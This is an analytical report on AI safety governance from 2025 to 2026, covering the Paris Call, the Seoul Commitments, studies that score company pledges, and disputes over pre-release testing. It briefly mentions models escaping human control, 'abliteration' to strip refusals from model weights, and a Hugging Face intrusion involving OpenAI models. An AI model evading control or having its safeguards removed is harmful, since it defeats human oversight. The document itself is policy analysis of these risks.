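Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Of the 20, only Canada and the United Arab Emirates are home to companies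 that made the Seoul Commitments. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026).

### From the White House to the Élysée

The American government preferred its own arrangement. Later in September, President Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement as focused mainly on self-regulation. The headline of Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) calls it a "moral" accord, which is a fair description because the agreement has no legal force.

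France's absence from the Call for Control made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron held his own meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people joined the talks at the Élysée Palace or by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft among them. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

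The signatories credit the declaration to earlier work, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul Commitments, the G7's AI meeting at Évian, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. They do not mention the February 2025 Paris summit, although France hosted it, or the New Delhi summit, probably because the Paris Call returns to the severe risks that those two summits mostly set aside.

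### The three commitments

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. Its three commitments have no deadlines.

First, governments, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They emphasise cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that become more autonomous or escape human control. They recognise that an existing international network of government testing bodies could help make results comparable. They also agree to publish "non-sensitive" evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress-test results.

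A standard format would help because companies' reports under the Hiroshima Code are hard to compare and those under the EU code are confidential. But the signatories do not define "non-sensitive" or say who decides what it covers. The most alarming results, such as evidence that a model can help someone make a pathogen, are often the ones there is most reason to keep secret.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. This is the strongest sentence in the declaration, but its effect depends on the country. It adds no new obligation where the standards are already law or where none exist. It could make a difference where an authority recognises a technical standard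 without making it compulsory, because signatories have promised to follow it.

Under the same heading, governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The stated aims are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. The EU gave up its planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI in early 2025, so it is notable that the French, Dutch and Finnish leaders raised the subject again, though they did not promise any legislation.

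Third, the signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They call rapid alert systems "essential" but are much less definite about the details. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other warning signs. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not set a reporting deadline or name a body to receive reports, whereas New York's law and the EU code do both.

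The Hugging Face attack suggests the uses and limits of such a system. OpenAI learned what its models had done days after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, so it could not have warned anyone in time. A channel for victims to alert developers might have shortened the delay. The declaration allows for information sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies, but nobody has yet agreed to run the channel.

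### Firm promises and qualified ones

The most specific part of the Paris Call is a short list addressed to developers of frontier models. The strength of the promises varies a great deal:

| What developers promise | Wording | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | "Commit" | No recipient or date; a risk that nobody has looked for is not a known risk |
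| Have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | "Commit" | Covers only operations within the developer's control; sets no conditions for a shutdown |
| Support testing by qualified independent evaluators | "Commit", but "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements" |
| Have clear governance with enough resources and independent oversight | "Committed to working on" | No date for finishing the work |
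| Monitor emerging capabilities, test models internally and protect researchers who raise concerns | "Recognize the importance" | No explicit promise to do it |
| Address the removal of safeguards from models | "Acknowledge the risk" | No promise of any particular measure |

The promise of shutdown mechanisms is the most significant. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily accepted something close to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The promise also covers training and internal use, the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened and over which the AI Office's authority is disputed. However, the Paris Call does not specify any level of danger at which a developer must act, so a company could have a working shutdown mechanism and never use it. A developer also has no control over copies of a model whose weights it has publicly released.

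The last row covers those copies. The signatories mention "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They want to address the risk while preserving the benefits of open models for research and safety. Some signatories have a stake in this trade-off, since Mistral releases open models and Hugging Face hosts them.

The qualified promise on independent evaluation is the clearest retreat from September's Call for Control, in which leaders asked for independent evaluation with "sufficient access", without adding "where appropriate". Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, so they accepted weaker wording within seven weeks, presumably to get companies to sign. The reference to existing practices further weakens the promise, because a developer that lets outsiders test very little could argue that this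 is its existing practice.

Governments made one firm promise of their own, to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees and "other relevant stakeholders", to raise concerns without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This would cover many more people than the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53. But in most countries, the government would also need a law to stop companies from dismissing employees who use these channels.

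### Who signed

The official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Four of the companies are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face), and the others are Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs and Sakana AI. Most early reports used these figures. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and "is being updated".

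The Government of the Netherlands published a later list on 10 November. It names nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither government explains the change. The Dutch list is the better source for the countries, but Sakana AI's status is uncertain.

In the Canadian version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The Canadian page went online about an hour before the French one, so it may have used an earlier draft. The extra word has little practical effect, since the declaration does not set out who would verify what.

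The Dutch list includes three of the six major powers that stayed out of the Call for Control (France, Japan and the United Kingdom) but not the United States, China or India. Germany and the European Commission are also absent, although both had supported the September text.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important corporate signatories because they build some of the most capable models. Google, their main rival at the frontier, did not sign, and neither did Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. Several of the companies that signed are not frontier developers in the usual sense, such as Black Forest Labs, best known for image generators, and Synthesia, best known for AI-generated video presenters.

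For many signatories, the Paris Call adds little to what they had already promised. Seven of the ten companies on the Canadian list, all except Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia, had signed the EU Code of Practice, which is stricter on outside testing, security and incident reports. An effective international code would have to bind companies that had not already accepted tougher terms, and the most important of those, Meta, again did not sign.

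### Compared with the Seoul Commitments

| | Seoul Commitments (2024) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 20 companies | Nine countries and nine or ten companies, in one text |
| Safety framework | Each company publishes its own by February 2025 | Everyone works on a common framework, with no date |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold | Have the means to shut a model down |
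| Independent evaluation | Consider the results "as appropriate" | Support evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | No specific promise | Share information, with no deadline |
| Liability and whistleblowers | Not covered | Governments recognise the need for clear liability and promise channels for whistleblowers |

The Paris Call covers more subjects than the Seoul Commitments but is weaker on the central one, which is when to hold back a model. At Seoul, companies accepted that some risks would be too great and promised to hold back a model that posed them. The Paris signatories did not repeat that promise. They say they are "building on existing frameworks", so it presumably still applies to the five of them that made it at Seoul (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI). The other Paris signatories have never made it.

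The Paris Call is also harder to check than the Seoul Commitments, which required a particular document by a particular date, so outsiders could see which companies had failed to deliver. The Paris Call sets no deadline for its public repository and standard reports, so a watchdog group could look for them but could not say they were late. Its membership is also narrower. The Seoul signatories included Google, Meta and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to TVC News.

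The Paris Call goes further on regulation than the earlier company texts. The companies agreed on "the need for a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and accepted the oversight of national authorities in principle. The tone differs from that of Vice President Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris summit. But people who disagree about regulation can all support "clear" and "predictable" rules. A supporter of the AI Act could read the phrase as an argument for enforcing the Act, while a critic could read it as an argument for simplifying the Act. The signatories mention neither the Act nor the EU code, and no government promised to pass a new law.

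A developer that publicly promises shutdown mechanisms but does not build them might still face a claim like the one California brought against OpenAI a week after the Paris meeting, at least in places with similar laws against misleading the public.

### The criticism from CeSIA

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, judged the Paris Call too weak, Stanciuc reported. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had predicted in its earlier *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") that companies would abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles. It wants a body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which develops safety standards and carries out inspections. The AI body would set common red lines and check that developers respect them. CeSIA also cited a declaration by 145 university professors in Germany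 calling for binding safety rules and an international agreement.

CeSIA concedes that data centres differ from nuclear facilities but thinks some methods of control would carry over. But inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, while a model's dangerous capabilities may not show up until someone finds the right way to test for them. The agency would also need the cooperation of the United States and China, neither of which signed even the voluntary text. These are reasons to doubt that governments could create such an agency soon, but they do not make the Paris Call any stronger.

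Macron defended the declaration in a post on X, writing that the participants had all made commitments on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists these as independent public assessments of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Macron added that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety. His summary omits that developers agreed to independent evaluation only where appropriate, and to publish only non-sensitive findings. At least one participant, Bessent, represented a government that did not sign.

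A more modest defence is that the declaration is a starting point. The signatories say they aim to lay "the necessary foundations" for safe adoption, and a common evaluation method would help any regulator that later wanted to set limits. Some experienced critics of weak rules evidently thought the text worth supporting. The Canadian list includes four civil society signatories, among them SaferAI, whose head, Henry Papadatos, had criticised gaps in the EU code, and Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero.

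At the G7 summit in June, Altman said that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to Newsday (2026). He and CeSIA therefore agree in public that governments should set the rules. They may still disagree about how strict the rules should be, and the Paris Call does not show whether they do.

### The G20 and the United Nations

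The signatories did not schedule a follow-up meeting or create a secretariat. Britain has the most concrete plan for further work. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported. After the Paris meeting, Britain planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

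The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States, China and India are all members. But all three supported the New Delhi declaration because it required almost nothing of anyone, and Britain could easily end up with a similar text. A narrow agreement on how to classify and report incidents might have a better chance than common risk limits, because it would not require any country to hold back its own developers.

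On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in the Dominican Republic Post. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted more transparency about near misses as well as serious incidents. Including near misses would go beyond most reporting rules, which apply only once harm is serious, and would help to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack.

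Other participants had broader aims. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of computing power to give poorer countries a basic level of access. The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South.

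According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council the next day that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also wanted companies to be accountable, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned public trust because governments held manufacturers to account. He called for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" for autonomous weapons. For frontier models he asked only for a framework based on principles, so even the most ambitious of these proposals would not necessarily produce binding law.

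The timetable is also very tight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the UN News Service described the request in the Bridgetown speech as one to begin discussions. Starting discussions is probably a more realistic expectation for a year's work. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and member states had not chosen a successor when he spoke. He said he would advise his successor that humanity has to control AI properly to keep control of its world.

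## What scoring studies found about kept and unkept promises

Companies signed the Paris Call only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will keep the promises they made in it. Researchers have had more time to study earlier promises, and some have scored companies on them. The oldest promises they scored are those the White House obtained in 2023, just before the G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code.

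Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. Test their models adversarially, with staff and outside experts.
2. Share information on risks with governments and other companies.
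3. Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Watermark or label AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish their models' capabilities, limitations and proper uses.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The G7 and the Seoul signatories later repeated much of this list. The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then released, so a company whose models never reached that level had promised very little. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues.

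### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording. For example, they divided the seventh commitment into four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children.

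The researchers gathered what each company had published by the end of 2024, such as model cards, blog posts and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements. A company's score is the percentage of the 30 indicators it met.

A zero means the team found too little public evidence. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would get a zero for security.

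The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people choosing at random between two scores would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. For example, no one had defined what "protecting children" required. Meta got that point for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The team doubted that such general commitments meant much.

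### What the sixteen companies had disclosed

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and labels | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
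| Information sharing | 53% |
| Adversarial testing | 35% |
| AI for society's problems | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

Companies whose main models did not produce audio or images, including Anthropic, automatically received full marks for watermarking. The eight companies whose models did produce them averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

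The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for weight security, with eleven companies at zero, while its results section gives 22.9%. The averages differ because Palantir receives full marks in the detailed tables, as it does not develop frontier models, but counts as a zero in the 17% figure. Weight security is the worst result either way. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats.

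The companies did best where disclosure also served their business. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helped market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Wang and colleagues also found that the first signatories, who signed in July, averaged 69%, while the September group averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, and all other companies averaged 41%. These are nearly the same finding, because the Forum's six members were all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to explain much. Forum membership also earned points directly because it satisfied two of the indicators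 on information sharing, but this accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Most of the rest is probably due to the kind of company that joins. The promises suit companies that build frontier models better than companies that mainly sell software, and Wang and colleagues suspect something similar about the first signatories.

They recommended that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit each company's role, and let the public check them, for example through a progress report after six months.

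### Twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025, SaferAI published a study by Stelling and colleagues of twelve frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul. They examined what each framework committed the company to do. They did not check whether the companies kept those commitments, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it kept a third of its promises.

The study scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The criteria came from a risk management scheme that SaferAI researchers had adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A framework got 10% on a criterion for barely acknowledging the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 90% for comprehensive detail. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored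 lower than firm commitments such as "we will".

Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Some of the weakest results concern the most severe risks:

- On measures against loss of control, the median was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
- No framework scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet.
- No framework scored above 10% for measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to get around them may succeed.
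- On a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, the best mark was 50%, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared. Every one of the twelve had promised at Seoul to stop in such a case.

The study covers only signatories that published a framework, which makes the group as a whole look better. If the eight signatories without one had been scored as zero, the median would have been 10.5%.

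The scores also reflect a single point in time. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings that July, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### How to get from 18% to 54%

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. They call this the "peer ceiling", and it came to 54%, three times the median. For each criterion they took the highest mark that any company got, multiplied it by the criterion's weight and added up the results:

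**peer ceiling = sum of (weight × best mark by any company)**

Suppose there are only three companies and three criteria:

| | Thresholds (weight 50%) | Outside audit (weight 30%) | Testing schedule (weight 20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| Company B | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Company C | 10% | 0% | 75% | 20% |
| Best mark | 50% | 50% | 75% | 55% |

Company A's total is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 30. The ceiling combines A's thresholds, B's audit and C's schedule, which gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 55. The best company here scores 30%, but each element of the 55% ceiling is already in at least one company's framework.

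In the study by Stelling and colleagues, 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the five that SaferAI considered the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Naver shared the top mark for board oversight of risk, Nvidia had the best provisions on safety drills, and Amazon had the most detailed security measures. The researchers suggest that frontier developers could learn from these companies. They also suggest that companies with weaker models may promise more because they are less likely to have to keep those promises.

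The ceiling is useful but probably a little too high, because marking involves judgement and taking the best of twelve marks tends to pick out the generous ones. SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, which the study discloses, because it helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third overall with 24% and got the highest mark for its risk committee, external audits and security thresholds, so part of the evidence that companies can meet SaferAI's standard comes from a document that SaferAI helped to write.

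### The AI Safety Index and the missing Seoul tracker

The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition, the latest as of early December, grades nine companies on much more than their promises. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

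The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Five replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six results.

Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest domain, with no grade above a D+. Mistral came last even though it had signed both the Seoul Commitments and the EU Code of Practice.

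Four of the eight companies the institute graded in its previous edition, in winter 2025, got a lower grade this time, and only Meta improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the new edition as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The written pledges to pause are better evidence of this than the grades. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and one new expert joined the panel, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean worse conduct.

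The index also gives companies credit for some things that are not safety practices, such as answering the institute's own survey. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still test its models carefully.

Only one of the 37 indicators specifically concerns the Seoul Commitments. The Midas Project ran a tracker dedicated to them in February 2025, but nobody appears to have published a comparable one in 2026. This gap matters because a framework published in 2025 is weak evidence of whether the company followed it in 2026.

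The table compares the three sets of results for the twelve companies in SaferAI's study.

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
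| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |

The studies rank the companies in a similar order, but their scores differ widely. OpenAI scored 83% for showing that it had done something to match loosely worded promises, but 33% for how fully its framework described mature risk management. The order is therefore more informative than the percentages. However, the rankings are not entirely independent, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks.

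Companies' rankings can also change with the scoring method. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at commitments in the frameworks, where Google DeepMind often writes "may", while other assessments also count research and model cards.

### When silence counts as failure

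Companies can fairly object that the White House study marked them down for not disclosing what they did. Only the sixth of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. Secrecy about weight security is also easy to defend, since a detailed public account might help someone steal the weights.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises they did not document. But they reply that these were prominent public commitments, that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish, and that most could disclose more without weakening their security. At least one company had met each indicator on weight security, and apparently did not consider the disclosure too dangerous.

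Amazon's results suggest that both sides are partly right. At the end of 2024, it had only one of the three points for weight security. A few weeks later it published its Seoul framework, which contained nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards it used, and SaferAI gave it the highest mark for such measures. Amazon is unlikely to have built all these protections in a few weeks, so the low score probably reflected what it had disclosed more than how well it protected its models. The framework also showed that Amazon could safely disclose much more.

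The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, does not grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough to judge. This is fairer to the companies, but its grades leave out one of the most important safeguards.

SaferAI has a stronger case for penalising silence, because a framework is supposed to tell outsiders what the company will do. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company may do more or less than it writes down, and that they could not tell which. They also checked only whether a framework described a process, so a company could meet their criteria with thresholds far too high.

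### How much the weights matter

Every total score depends on a judgment about what is important. Stelling and colleagues set their weights by their own assessment of what makes risk management effective. The White House study has no explicit weights, but it has seven indicators for public reporting and two for rewards for reporting flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If each of the eight promises counted equally, the average would fall from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place. OpenAI would still be first and Apple last. The weights therefore affect close comparisons much more than the general picture.

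SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 marks, so a company that disagrees with one can point to the sentence in its framework that it thinks the researchers misread. The index is harder to test this way because the experts' individual grades are confidential.

### Is aviation a fair comparison?

Stelling and colleagues call their standard "aspirational" and accept that scores may be low partly because the field is young. They defend the standard by arguing that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that the AI industry may not be able to become safe by learning slowly from accidents, as aviation did, because some of the possible accidents would be irreversible.

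That the field is young excuses weak risk analysis more than weak governance, and SaferAI's figures are consistent with this. The peer ceiling was only 39% in risk analysis, where the median was 17%, but 75% in governance, where the median was 20%.

Some of the zero scores were for promises that companies could keep without new science. For example, none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, though any of them could do so immediately.

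## Disputed breaches and whether the codes caused any change

None of these scores can show whether a company broke a particular promise. A few public disputes provide stronger evidence, because outsiders can compare the wording of a promise with what the company did.

### British testers and American models

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the two sides had negotiated the wording but not the technical details. British officials then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, and Britain settled for testing models on the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

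The statement on testing from the Bletchley summit that November was weaker than its publicity suggested. A UK government press release announced a "ground-breaking plan" to test models before and after release. In the chair's statement, as the UK government published it, companies and governments recognise the importance of collaborating on tests, but no company promises to hand over a model. Governments accept a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". This gave Britain little claim to test most frontier models, which come from the United States.

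In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain access to their models before release. A month later, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) described "real engagement" from leading companies and mentioned one frontier model that the institute had tested before launch. By January 2025, according to TIME, it had tested at least three before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each company in Sunak's deal had therefore given early access at least once, so the initial lack of access looks more like delay than refusal.

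The promise is hard to check beyond that. The institute often keeps confidential both its results and whether a company acted on them. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had submitted their latest models before release. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

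The arrangement partly broke down for about six weeks in autumn 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, reportedly the first time a company had withheld a major model (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1*). OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 22 September, both companies launched more models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and reports suggested that the institute would not get these (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

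Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them, so that the US government could secure its own systems first. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access "as quickly as possible", and OpenAI declined to comment. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

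Neither company clearly broke the Seoul Commitments, which ask signatories to consider governments' test results only "as appropriate". Anthropic did depart from the 2023 deal, if that deal still applied. An informal request from one government was enough to override a promise to another, and Britain had no legal means of objecting. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", as quoted by The Next Web. It was reasonable for the American government to want to look first at models with strong hacking skills. But according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the administration has declined to publish the framework for its AI security work, so the public can't tell whether American testing is an adequate substitute.

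### Gemini 2.5 Pro and other late reports

Several developers released models in 2025 without a safety report, or published one only weeks later.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card after 22 days; detailed results after 34 | The release was "experimental" |
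| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August, according to TIME | None reported |

The best-documented case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google promoted as its most capable model yet but launched without a safety report. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this violated promises Google had made to the White House and at an international summit. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had told TechCrunch that the company had run safety tests and would publish a model card once the model was ready for full production. But Google had already opened the "experimental" model to all its free users. The detailed test results, published on 28 April, showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

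On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". It lists 63 signatories from the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They asked Google DeepMind to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model with the dates of their tests.

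Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul. It told TIME that the AI Security Institute and outside groups, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested the model. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

The complaint about lateness has weak support in the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for reporting on a new model. The letter's complaint about outside testers is stronger, because the signatories promised to explain those testers' role and Google took five months to name any. Google's "experimental" label is a poor excuse, since the commitments require risk assessment before deployment and make no exception for trial versions that anyone can use.

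No official body ruled on the dispute. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked the British government how it assessed Google's compliance. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework. Clark did not assess the Gemini release.

OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 was legally neater, because the Seoul Commitments cover only frontier models. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But this reading lets a developer exempt a new model by pointing to a stronger one of its own, even if the new model is ahead of most competitors' products.

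The delay over deep research may have mattered more, because the late report contained OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning about biological threats. Paying customers had been using the product for three weeks when the report came out.

### How companies relaxed their frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. The most controversial revisions concern what a developer will do if its competitors are less careful.

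In a footnote to its October 2024 framework, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

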